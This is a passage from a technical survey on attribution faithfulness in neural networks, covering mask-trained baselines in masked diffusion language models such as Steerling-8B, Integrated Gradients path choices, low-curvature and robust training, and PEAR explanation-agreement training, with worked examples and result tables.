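Madsen, Reddy and Chandar tested only classifiers built on a model that already had a mask token, and left causal language models, the kind behind most chatbots, to future work. They suggest that developers could mask random tokens in the input while still training the model to generate the original output. They also mention using the prompt to tell an instruction-following model that a marker stands for redacted text. This needs no training, but an analyst would have to check whether the model then treats the marker as missing information.

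Tests on generative models in 2025 and 2026 have removed text in several ways. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top-ranked tokens with whitespace. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes whole sentences from inputs to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* hides up to 20 percent of the context from the model's attention. Deleting whole sentences leaves more natural text than scattered gaps do, and the 20 percent limit keeps the input closer to the original. But the effect of a removal can be attributed to lost evidence only if the model was trained with that kind of removal, since otherwise the model may be reacting to the gap itself.

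*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses a different flaw. Some tests partly hide each token according to its score, so an attribution with generally high scores leaves more of the input intact and can look more faithful for that reason alone. The paper rescales the attributions so that each retains the same expected amount of information. This makes the comparison fairer but does not train the model to handle the altered inputs.

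Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned a generative model with masks, but its answers to medical questions still shifted under masking, as described earlier. One possible reason is that each word had a fixed 50 percent chance of being masked in training, while the tests hid up to 90 percent of the words, far more than the model would normally have seen. A random masking rate would have covered the whole range. This can't be the full explanation, because an image classifier fine-tuned in the same way showed almost no shift.

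## Masking as part of language-model pretraining

Causal language models learn by next-token prediction, which involves no mask token. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p\bigl(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1}\bigr),$$

where $x^i$ is the token at position $i$ in a text of $n$ tokens. The model always predicts from real tokens. It meets short contexts at the beginning of every text, but it never meets a gap in the middle, as in "The capital of ___ is". No input value has come to mean "no information here", so a vector of zeros or a padding token in that position is simply unfamiliar.

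A developer could add random masks to next-token training. *Masked diffusion* language models are a more direct option, because they learn by filling in masked tokens and generate text the same way.

### How masked diffusion creates a baseline

For each training text, the software draws a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with the mask token with probability $t$. The model then predicts the original tokens. If $M$ is the set of masked positions and $x_t$ the masked text, the loss is

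$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,x_t}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} -\ln p\bigl(x^i \mid x_t\bigr)\right].$$

Suppose "capital" and "France" are masked. The model receives "The ___ of ___ is", and the loss for this text is the average of $-\ln p$ for the two missing words. The model generates new text by starting from a row of mask tokens and filling them in over several steps.

RoBERTa's pretraining also fills gaps, but at a low, fixed masking rate. Here the rate varies over the whole range, and dividing by $|M|$ balances light and heavy masking. Take one masked token to be predicted, and count the cases in which $m$ of the other $n-1$ tokens are also missing. With a uniform rate, their total weight in the loss is

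$$\binom{n-1}{m}\,\frac{1}{m+1}\int_0^1 t^{m+1}(1-t)^{n-1-m}\,dt = \frac{1}{n(n+1)},$$

which does not depend on $m$. Without the division, heavily masked texts would dominate, because they contain more tokens to predict.

As in masked fine-tuning, the best possible prediction for a missing token is its true frequency given the visible tokens. When "France" is masked, an ideal model spreads its prediction for the next word over many capitals, in proportion to how often each one follows the visible words. "France" therefore has a large removal effect on "Paris", while "of" has almost none because it can be inferred from the neighbouring words.

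### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs. The company's February 2026 release post, *Steerling-8B*, called it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its input context. The technical report that followed, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, is also the company's own account of its model. Andreas Madsen, who led the work on masked fine-tuning, is a co-author of the report.

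The model processes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each token can attend to all tokens in its own block and in earlier blocks, but not to those in later blocks. A concept module before the output layer splits each prediction into contributions from about 34,000 labelled concepts, about 101,000 unlabelled ones and a remainder. The input attribution doesn't depend on this split.

Madsen and colleagues define the input attribution of a token as its removal effect on the logit $\ell_y$ of the output token $y$, with the mask token as the baseline. To compute it, they use Integrated Gradients on the token embeddings:

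$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \bigl(T_i - T_{\text{mask}}\bigr)^{\!\top}\, \nabla_{T^{(s)}}\, \ell_y, \qquad T^{(s)} = T_{\text{mask}} + \frac{s}{S}\bigl(T_i - T_{\text{mask}}\bigr).$$

$T_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $T_{\text{mask}}$ is the embedding of the mask token, and $S$ is the number of points on the line between them. They argue that this baseline matters because earlier uses of Integrated Gradients on language models started from zeros or padding, which those models had never learned to treat as missing information.

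Using the logit as the prediction score causes a separate problem. Adding the same number to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. If masking "the" lowered every logit by 2, the word would have a removal effect of 2 on every output even though no prediction changed. Using a log-probability or the difference between two logits as the score avoids this.

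### Whether training covers a nearly complete prompt

Measuring the effect of removing one prompt token requires the model's output on the prompt with only that token masked. How often training produces such inputs depends on how the software samples the masking rate. Madsen and colleagues sample a separate rate for each 64-token block, so one block can be almost intact while the next is almost entirely masked. They do this to show the model more varied partially masked contexts.

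Because each block has its own masking rate, a long prompt rarely keeps nearly all of its tokens. A prompt of 512 tokens fills eight blocks. If the eight rates are independent and uniform, their average has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around 50 percent, so the share of missing tokens usually lies between 30 and 70 percent. All eight rates fall below 10 percent only once in 100 million cases, compared with once in ten for a single shared rate.

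This makes nearly complete long prompts rare in training, but the model's output on them is probably still meaningful. When Steerling-8B generates text, all the earlier blocks are complete, and its benchmark results show that it can use such contexts. One gap among 512 tokens is unlikely to cause a much larger problem than no gaps.

The instruction-tuned version has better coverage. For this stage, Madsen and colleagues draw one masking rate per conversation from a uniform distribution and mask both the user's messages and the answer, although they compute the loss only on the answer. They otherwise follow the recipe of LLaDA, an earlier masked diffusion model whose instruction tuning masks only the final answer. A model can therefore go through its last stage of training without seeing a masked prompt, so a mask token learned in pretraining may not be a valid baseline in the finished assistant.

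### One moving token or all of them

The formula for $\phi_i$ describes a path for one token's embedding. The meaning of the score also depends on what happens to the other tokens' embeddings along that path, which the formula doesn't specify.

If the other tokens keep their real values, the average-slope identity given earlier implies that the score equals the removal effect, apart from the error of the approximating sum. But this is a wasteful way to compute removal effects. With 50 points per token, a 500-token prompt requires 25,000 forward and backward passes, whereas masking each token in turn gives the exact effects in 501 runs.

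If all the tokens move from the mask embedding to their real values together, 50 passes are enough for the whole prompt. This is the more likely reading, because it requires few passes and is how Integrated Gradients normally works. The scores then add up to the change in the logit when the entire prompt is masked, but they generally don't equal the effects of removing individual tokens.

The near-synonyms "gripping" and "thrilling" from the previous section show how much the two readings can differ. The probability of "positive" was 0.95 with both words, 0.90 with either one alone, and 0.50 with neither. If one word moves at a time, each gets a score of 0.05. If both move together, their scores have to add up to 0.45.

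A simple experiment could settle the question. Guide Labs' *Steerling* software package for the model includes notebooks for feature attribution and runs on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A user could mask one token and compare the fall in the logit with that token's score, then mask the whole prompt and compare the fall with the sum of the scores.

### Blended embeddings

Madsen and colleagues also claim that the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask token to the real token, but it was trained only on the two ends. A vector made of 40 percent "France" and 60 percent mask, for example, never occurs in training.

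Whether this matters depends on which tokens move. If only one does, the score equals the difference between the logits at the two ends of the path, whatever happens in between. If the model reacted strangely to blended embeddings, the sum could converge more slowly, but its limit would not change. The attribution would therefore be valid without the claim about the path.

If all the tokens move together, the ends determine only the total. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from 0 (masked) to 1 (real) for "gripping" and "thrilling". The simplest function with the four probabilities above is

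$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.5 + 0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 - 0.35\,x_1x_2,$$

and Integrated Gradients gives each word 0.225. Now suppose the model also reacts to half-masked embeddings of "gripping", so that its output is

$$f(x_1,x_2) - 0.6\,x_1(1-x_1)\,x_2.$$

Like the terms added in an earlier section, this one leaves all four probabilities unchanged, so no training text could reveal it. In between, it lowers the output by at most 0.15. Along the path where $x_1 = x_2 = \alpha$, it adds

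$$-0.6\int_0^1 (1-2\alpha)\,\alpha\,d\alpha = 0.1$$

to the score of "gripping" and takes 0.1 from "thrilling". The scores become 0.325 and 0.125. One word now appears to matter more than twice as much as the other, although the model treats them identically in every input it was trained on.

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and nobody has shown that Steerling-8B has dips of this kind. A network may well interpolate smoothly between two points it was trained on. But the technical report describes problems with vectors that were absent from training. After pretraining, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model towards chosen topics by adding a concept's vector to its hidden states. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, and the steered text was of lower quality than ordinary output. They attributed this to the additions being out-of-distribution,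 and added a training phase that included them. In a controlled comparison, this phase raised the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14 out of 2 and left the general benchmarks essentially unchanged. Blended embeddings are a milder case, because they lie between two vectors the model was trained on, but the model was not trained on the blends themselves.

An analyst can avoid blends by estimating Shapley values, because every input in that calculation is an ordinary masked text. The estimate takes one run per token for each sampled order, so 20 orders of a 500-token prompt take 10,000 runs.

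### What Guide Labs measured

Training with masks supports validity, one of the two conditions for faithfulness described earlier, at least for fully masked tokens. The other condition, effect prediction, requires a separate measurement. Madsen and colleagues report four interpretability metrics, all about the concept module: whether it detects the labelled concepts, whether labelled and unlabelled concepts overlap, how much of the output passes through concepts, and whether a concept's vector points to related words. None of these metrics measures how well a token's score predicts the effect of masking it.

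The paper's claim that interpretability improves with scale is based on these metrics, so it doesn't extend to input attribution. A larger model could detect concepts better while its Integrated Gradients scores became worse at predicting the effect of removing parts of the input.

A direct test would take little compute for a model like this. An experimenter could mask random groups of prompt tokens, record the change in log-probability, and compare it with the sum of the tokens' scores. Repeating the test with zeros and padding as baselines could show whether any agreement is due to the mask baseline. Either result would be informative, because the model has trained on masked inputs like those used in the test.

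### Which moment of generation to explain

A causal model predicts each token once, from the tokens before it. Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, fills in a block one position at a time, choosing the position where it is most confident and recomputing its predictions after each step. The same output token therefore has many different logits during generation, which raises the question of which one to explain.

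Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris, which is the French capital". If the model fills in "Paris" first, masking "France" in the prompt at that step removes nearly all the evidence for "Paris". Masking "France" once the answer is finished has a much smaller effect on "Paris", because the word "French" is also visible. Both measurements are correct, but a reader who wants to know why the model wrote "Paris" probably needs the first.

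*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) separates several such questions. One is *prompt-to-output attribution*, or how the prompt shaped the final text. It is scored by the log-probability of that text given the prompt, and it includes influence that passes through the whole sequence of steps. Other questions concern individual stages of the process, and the paper concludes that no single evaluation standard fits them all. The Integrated Gradients formula for Steerling-8B explains one logit in one state of the text. It treats influence through earlier choices, such as a word the model filled in because of the prompt, as part of that state and not as the prompt's effect.

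*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) presents a method that computes a separate attribution for each step and layer. At a given step, the method runs the model once with the real prompt and once with every prompt token masked, keeping the text generated so far the same. It then applies Integrated Gradients along the straight line between the two sets of activations at the chosen layer. Its prediction score is based on log-probabilities, so it doesn't have the problem with the level of the logits.

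All positions move together here, and the scores add up to the effect of inserting the whole prompt. A token's score is its share of that total, which can differ from the effect of removing the token alone. The path has the same weakness as before, because activations halfway between the two runs may not correspond to any text. In deeper layers, attention has already mixed information between positions, so the activation at "France" no longer describes only that word. Part of the total can also go to the positions of the generated text, since their activations differ between the two runs too.

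Aswal and Hudelot present the method as a low-compute first check of a hypothesis before experiments that intervene on the model. They tested it on DiffuGPT-M, a small masked diffusion model adapted from GPT-2. On puzzles that require following a chain of facts, facts in the right chain received much more of the support for correct answers than randomly chosen facts did. On a task about word meanings, they tested whether the model was biased towards "yes" because "yes" and "no" answers drew on the prompt at different depths. For both answers, the attributions were centred just above layer 7 of 24, which counts against that explanation. These results are plausible, but they don't show that an individual token's score predicts the effect of masking that token.

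Another option is to use different words, rather than the mask token, as the baseline. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this to compare the internal connections that causal and diffusion models use for the same task. For each example, it changes the visible words that determine the right answer and leaves the pattern of masks alone. The same change can be made in both kinds of model, even though causal models have no mask token. It also avoids a possible ambiguity, because a diffusion model's mask token marks a position to fill in as well as missing information. However, replacing "France" with "Germany" measures the effect of naming a different country rather than the effect of not specifying one, which is what masking "France" measures.

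### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table lists average scores, in percent, over seven benchmarks for the base models and over six, some of them different, for the instruction-tuned versions. LLaDA is the other masked diffusion model in the comparison.

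| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores 6.2 points, or 11 percent, below the six other base models, whose mean is 57.8. After instruction tuning, it scores 11.8 points, or 26 percent, below the other five models, whose mean is 45.4. The other models' scores come from separate reports, which may have used slightly different test procedures. All of these models are well behind the strongest models of 2026.

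Masking alone cannot explain the gap. Steerling-8B was also trained with less computing power, includes the concept module, and saw little mathematics and code in pretraining. The base version of LLaDA scored slightly higher than LLaMA3, although it too was trained by masked diffusion. LLaDA was trained with more computing power than Steerling-8B and has no concept module.

The choice of masking rates lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Madsen and colleagues raised the typical rate from 20 to 80 percent during pretraining, and the score peaked around the middle of the run, then fell by about a quarter. In a follow-up test, they continued training the final checkpoint on 10 billion tokens, using either uniform rates or rates centred on 80 percent. Uniform rates raised MMLU from 29.8 to 41.6 percent, while rates centred on 80 percent lowered it to 28.0 percent but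 gave a slightly better result on grade-school mathematics. They used uniform rates from then on.

Measuring how much a trained baseline worsens performance would require comparing a causal model and a masked diffusion model with the same data, computing power and benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues trained both kinds at smaller sizes, each with and without the concept module. But the loss they report for the diffusion models is a bound on the quantity they computed for the causal models, so they compare models only within each kind. Those comparisons estimate the effect of adding the concept module, but not the effect of training with masks.

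## Training for smoothness and for agreement between explanations

Training with masks gives a model's masked scores a definite meaning, but it does not constrain the slopes at the full input. Developers can constrain these directly by making the prediction score smoother, so that the slope at the input is a better guide to how the score changes further away. They can also compute two explanations during training and penalise the model when they differ.

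### How smoothness could bring slopes and removals together

The curvature bound from an earlier section limits the gap between a removal effect and gradient times input to half the curvature times the squared distance to the baseline. If the baseline stays the same, reducing the curvature to a tenth also reduces this limit to a tenth.

A simpler option, *gradient regularisation*, penalises the size of the slopes:

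$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The rippling function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ shows why the penalty can help. The ripple raises the mean squared slope from 1 to 51 but never changes the score by more than 0.01, so even a light penalty favours removing it. Without the ripple, the slope is 1 everywhere, which matches the effect of moving $x$ from 0 to 1.

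But a model can have small slopes at the training examples and still have gradients that differ from its removal effects. The function $3x^2 - 2x^3$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and its slope is zero at both ends. If the training data contain only those two values of $x$, as with a word that is either masked or present, the slope penalty is zero even though the gradient is 0 and the removal effect is 1. Limiting the curvature to less than 2 along the whole segment would rule this function out, because it would keep the gap between the gradient and the removal effect below 1.

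Training can also make a model less sensitive to changes that move an input away from the data. Part of a typical gradient reflects such changes, and masking usually moves an input away from the data too. If a model ignored these changes, its gradient would lose the irrelevant part and the model would react less to the mask itself, so both explanations would depend more on what the features contribute. The difficulty is that robustness training usually covers tiny changes, whereas a mask replaces a whole word or patch.

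### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, designed image classifiers with a built-in penalty on curvature. They measure it relative to the size of the gradient:

$$C_f(x) = \frac{\lVert \nabla^2 f(x) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

The numerator is the largest curvature in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without the division, halving a model's output would halve its measured curvature, even though the model would be no straighter.

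Calculating second derivatives at every training step is slow, so the method penalises the layers that produce the curvature. For two layers of one variable each, $f(x) = h(g(x))$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{f''}{f'} = \frac{g''}{g'} + \frac{h''}{h'}\,g'.$$

The curvature of the whole is small if each layer is nearly straight and the earlier layer does not stretch its input much. Srinivas and his co-authors therefore made three changes to the network:

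- They replaced ReLU with a *centred softplus*, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1 + e^{\beta z}}{2}$. It approaches ReLU when $\beta$ is large and the straight line $z/2$ when $\beta$ is near zero. Training learns a separate $\beta$ for each layer and penalises large values.
- They rescaled the convolutional and fully connected layers so that none of them lengthens its input.
- They put a learned cap on how much each batch-normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal activity, can stretch its input, and penalised high caps.

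The table compares this design with other kinds of training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. *Adversarial training* uses images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. *Weight decay* penalises large weights.

| Training | Gradient size | Relative curvature | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 270.9 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 160 |
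| Gradient regularisation | 8.9 | 89.5 | 77.2 | 270 |
| Low-curvature design with gradient regularisation | 9.9 | 25.3 | 77.3 | 350 |
| Ordinary softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 70.4 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 63.8 | 77.0 | 500 |

The low-curvature design with gradient regularisation reduced relative curvature more than tenfold and lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points. Without the regularisation, the design did no better than ordinary softplus with weight decay, which needed no extra time. When random noise was added to the images, the gradients of the smoothest networks changed about a tenth as much as those of ordinary networks.

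These networks are still far from smooth enough to guarantee anything about removals. Dividing the curvature bound by the size of the gradient and the length of the step gives a relative gap of at most $C\lVert\delta\rVert/2$, where $\delta$ is the step and $C$ is the largest curvature along it, relative to the gradient at the input. If $C$ equals the average of 25.3 in the table, this limit is below 1 only for steps shorter than 0.08. With pixel values between 0 and 1, turning a single mid-grey pixel black is a step of 0.87. The actual gap may be much smaller, because the bound assumes that the curvature is at its maximum and in the worst direction along the whole step.

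The main experiments measured whether gradients stay stable under noise of up to 0.1, not whether they match removal effects. They used gradients of the training loss rather than of a logit. The method does not cover attention layers, so applying it to a transformer would require further work.

### Sensitivity along and away from the data

Ordinary image classifiers react more to small changes that move an image away from the data than to small changes along it. The 2023 robustness paper by Srinivas and colleagues examined how three training methods affect this imbalance: gradient regularisation, a related smoothness penalty, and training on noisy images. None of these methods treats the two kinds of change differently, so it is not obvious that they should correct the imbalance.

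They argue that the penalty should mainly remove sensitivity that the classifier does not need. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of a part along the data and a part away from it. The classifier needs the part along the data to distinguish real images, so shrinking that part increases the ordinary training loss. The other part can shrink without changing this loss, because no training image lies in those directions.

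In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the networks became steadily less sensitive to changes away from the data as the penalty increased, while their sensitivity to changes along the data stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain penalty strength, sensitivity to changes along the data fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The useful range of robustness therefore has both a lower and an upper limit, and a developer can find the upper limit by watching accuracy.

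The experiments compared the gradients with an image generator's estimate of how each photograph would have to change to look more typical. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which imitates human judgements of whether two images look alike. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked in the middle range and then fell. This is evidence about how the gradients look, and a gradient that looks like the object in a photograph can still be a poor predictor of the effect of covering part of that object.

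In a smaller test that came closer to an intervention, the experimenters added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits, where it carried no information about the digit, and then added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive. This shows that robust training can reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant content, although adding noise is a milder change than removing the content.

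### Whether gradients mark the features that matter

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests whether pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than pixels with small ones. Its test, DiffROAR, is a variant of ROAR (remove and retrain). It ranks the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient and creates two new datasets. One keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels and the other only the bottom $k$ percent, with all other pixels set to zero. The score is the accuracy of new networks trained on the first dataset minus the accuracy of new networks trained on the second. A random ranking scores zero on average.

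For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40 percent, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were better evidence of the class than those with the largest. But a small fully connected network scored above zero on photographs of house numbers, and a similar one did no better than random on pictures of clothing for most values of $k$. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero on all four datasets, and training against larger changes to the images raised their scores.

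DiffROAR has the same weakness as ROAR. It shows which pixels help a newly trained network, but the original network may rely on others. Shah and his co-authors therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels were informative. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that carries no information about it.

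Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99 percent of test images correctly, and setting the whole pattern block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged. Only the adversarially trained networks' gradients agreed with this removal test, highlighting just the digit, while the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks. The test is coarse because it removes one large block and records whether the predicted class changes, not how much the score changes.

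Shah and colleagues attribute the failure to *feature leakage*, in which the gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. In a version of the dataset where the digit was always at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit.

The paper reproduces the effect with inputs of ten numbers. In each input, one of the first five numbers is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every example correctly, and its slope with respect to each of them is 1, whichever one carries the class. Trained networks with one hidden layer showed the same pattern. Networks trained to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every number had a large slope only for the number that carried the class.

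The leaked slopes are correct as slopes, since raising any of the five numbers would raise the sum. But removing a number that is already zero has no effect, and gradient times input is also zero there. The two explanations conflict in this example because the gradient measures a slope and masking measures a contribution, and multiplying the gradient by the input resolves the conflict.

The example also shows that robustness and low curvature are different goals. Suppose the class-carrying number is +1. An attacker who lowers all five numbers by 0.35 changes the sum from 1 to −0.75, so the linear classifier fails. A more robust classifier could ignore any number between −0.35 and 0.35, move larger ones 0.35 towards zero, and add up the results. Its score under the same attack is 0.30, so it still classifies the input correctly.

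| Classifier | Slope at the +1 | Slope at the other four | Gradient times input at the +1 | Removal effect of the +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust version | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |

The robust classifier's gradient ranks the numbers in the same order as their removal effects, unlike the plain sum's gradient. But the kink that makes the classifier robust also creates a gap of 0.35 between gradient times input and the removal effect. A developer might therefore prefer the robust classifier for ranking the numbers correctly and the plain sum for accurately predicting the effects of removing them.

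### Robust training on medical records

These results may not apply to text, because a slightly changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, tried three kinds of robust training on a language model that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries.

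The study used gradient regularisation and adversarial training, both applied to the embeddings, and a form of token masking. For each batch, the masking procedure searched for a small set of tokens that preserved the model's output, masked the rest (around 90 percent), and trained the model to give the same output as before masking. The data came from 52,722 summaries, and specialists had marked the evidence for each code in 302 of them.

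The table shows the overlap between each explanation and the marked evidence, as an F1 score in percent. Each score is the mean over ten training runs, on a test set of 61 summaries. The last row shows a model trained on the marked evidence itself.

| Training | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.6 | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| Gradient regularisation | 33.0 | 33.1 | 37.7 |
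| Adversarial training | 31.4 | 31.4 | 35.4 |
| Token masking | 33.1 | 33.4 | 37.0 |
| Marked evidence | 32.0 | 32.2 | 42.2 |

Gradient regularisation and token masking improved the gradient-based explanations by 1.2 to 1.5 points, which is about as much as the scores varied between training runs. Adversarial training, which had the clearest benefit in the image experiments, did not help. Edin and his co-authors say they do not have enough evidence to conclude that the gains came from relying less on irrelevant words, and they suspect that methods designed for images are less suited to text.

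They also ran erasure tests and computed removal effects, LIME and KernelSHAP, but they scored each method separately instead of comparing the methods. Their study therefore cannot establish whether robust training brought the gradients closer to the removal effects. They also question two earlier studies that found more faithful explanations in robust text classifiers, because those studies used an erasure score that is not comparable between models.

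### Agreement as a training objective

Models can also be trained directly for agreement between explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization). For each training example, PEAR computes two attributions, the gradient and Integrated Gradients, then calculates the Pearson correlation $p$ of their scores and the Spearman correlation $s$ of their ranks by absolute score.

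The two correlations detect different conflicts. Adding 3 to every score in the attribution (−3, 1, 2) gives (0, 4, 5). The Pearson correlation between the two attributions is 1, but the feature with the largest absolute score in the first has the smallest in the second, and the Spearman correlation between the absolute scores is −0.5. Reversing the sign of every score instead gives a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of −1.

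Ranks stay constant while the scores change and then jump when two scores cross. Gradient-based training cannot use such steps, so the software replaces the ranks with *soft ranks*, a continuous approximation.

To reward agreement, the loss has to subtract the correlations:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\bigl[\mu\, s + (1-\mu)\, p\bigr]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of agreement relative to the task, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two correlations. The paper prints a plus sign in front of $\lambda$, but training minimises the loss, so this formula would push the correlations towards −1. With a task loss of 0.4 and $\lambda = 0.5$, it gives a loss of 0.7 for perfect agreement and −0.3 for perfect disagreement. A minus sign swaps these values. Agreement rose in the experiments, so the plus sign is probably a misprint, not an error in the training.

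Schwarzschild and his co-authors chose the gradient and Integrated Gradients because backpropagation requires differentiable explanations. They reasoned that making the slope at the input match the average slope along the path encourages the model to keep the same slope throughout. Neither explanation removes individual features, so any rise in agreement with LIME or SHAP would be an indirect effect of the loss.

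They trained networks with three hidden layers on Bank Marketing, California Housing and Electricity, three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On the California Housing test data, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ raised pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement between SmoothGrad, which is gradient-based, and LIME, which is masking-based, rose from 56 to 79 percent, although the loss included neither method. Chance agreement is 50 percent. Seven features form 21 pairs, so SmoothGrad and LIME went from agreeing on about 12 pairs to about 17.

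This evidence is more direct than that from the smoothness studies because it compares agreement between the two families before and after the change in training. Schwarzschild and his co-authors also report that agreement improved for every pair of methods and on all six measures used by Krishna and colleagues. But their small networks, with seven inputs, are much simpler than image classifiers and language models.

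### The cost in accuracy

The table gives test accuracy in percent with $\mu = 0.75$, the setting used in most of the experiments. The column for $\lambda = 0$ gives the results of ordinary training.

| Dataset | Linear model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
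| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on Electricity and 1.7 points on California Housing, and barely changed on Bank Marketing. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a loss acceptable if the network remains more accurate than a linear model, since people can explain a linear model without any of these methods. On California Housing, the ordinary network was only 3.3 points more accurate than the linear model, so training for agreement gave up about half of that advantage.

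The choice of $\mu$ also affects accuracy. With only the Pearson correlation in the loss ($\mu = 0$) and $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy on California Housing fell to 80.3 percent, below the linear model's.

### Whether the model only becomes more linear

PEAR may raise agreement by making the network almost linear. To test this, Schwarzschild and his co-authors took ten planes, each passing through three random data points, and fitted a linear function to the network's logit on each plane. On Electricity, the error of the linear fit fell as $\lambda$ rose, so the networks became more linear by this measure.

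They then trained networks without PEAR but with increasing weight decay. The error of the linear fit fell by a similar amount, but agreement hardly improved. They concluded that linearity alone is not enough to make explanations agree.

The conclusion is plausible, because some methods, such as the gradient and SHAP, disagree even on an exactly linear model. Training for agreement may therefore also change the model in another way, such as by making its weights more unequal. If one feature's weight is ten times another's, the two methods will usually rank the features in the same order, but if the weights are similar, whether the rankings match depends on the features' values. The experiments did not test this explanation.

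But the comparison with weight decay is weaker than it looks, because the linearity measure is an absolute error and also falls when the logits shrink. Halving every logit halves the error without making the network any more linear. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it may well have shrunk the logits. Dividing the error by the spread of the logits would distinguish networks that are more linear from those that only have smaller outputs. The low-curvature study divides by the size of the gradient for the same reason.

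If the networks are simpler, that can be an improvement. An ordinary network may contain curvature and interactions that its task does not need, and training that removes them makes gradients better at predicting the effect of removing a feature. The explanations then agree because the model has changed, and they describe the model that people will use. The Bank Marketing results fit this view, because a moderate weight on agreement barely reduced accuracy. On California Housing, the fall in accuracy suggests that training also removed some structure that the network needed. The trained network's explanations may agree more closely, but they no longer describe the patterns that made the original network more accurate.

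Another concern is that training could change only what the two chosen explanations measure. Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5\,(x_1 - x_2)^2 x_2$$

at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The last term and its slopes are zero wherever $x_1 = x_2$, which includes the whole path that Integrated Gradients uses. The gradient and Integrated Gradients therefore both give 2 and 1, in perfect agreement. But the removal effects are 0.5 and 1, so they rank the features in the opposite order.

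Doing this for thousands of examples would be harder for a network than doing it for one, since each example has its own path. The rise in agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME is also evidence that the change went beyond the pair of explanation methods used in training. Still, this case shows that a high value of the PEAR objective does not establish that either explanation can forecast the effect of a removal. Testing that would require comparing the forecasts with the measured effects of removals, before and after training.

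### Whether the explanations stay informative

Schwarzschild and his co-authors checked whether training made explanations agree by making them meaningless. They doubled the number of features by adding columns of random numbers, which cannot help the prediction, and counted how often at least one random column appeared among an explanation's top five features. Random rankings would place at least one there in more than 98 percent of cases.

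| Dataset and training | LIME | SHAP | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
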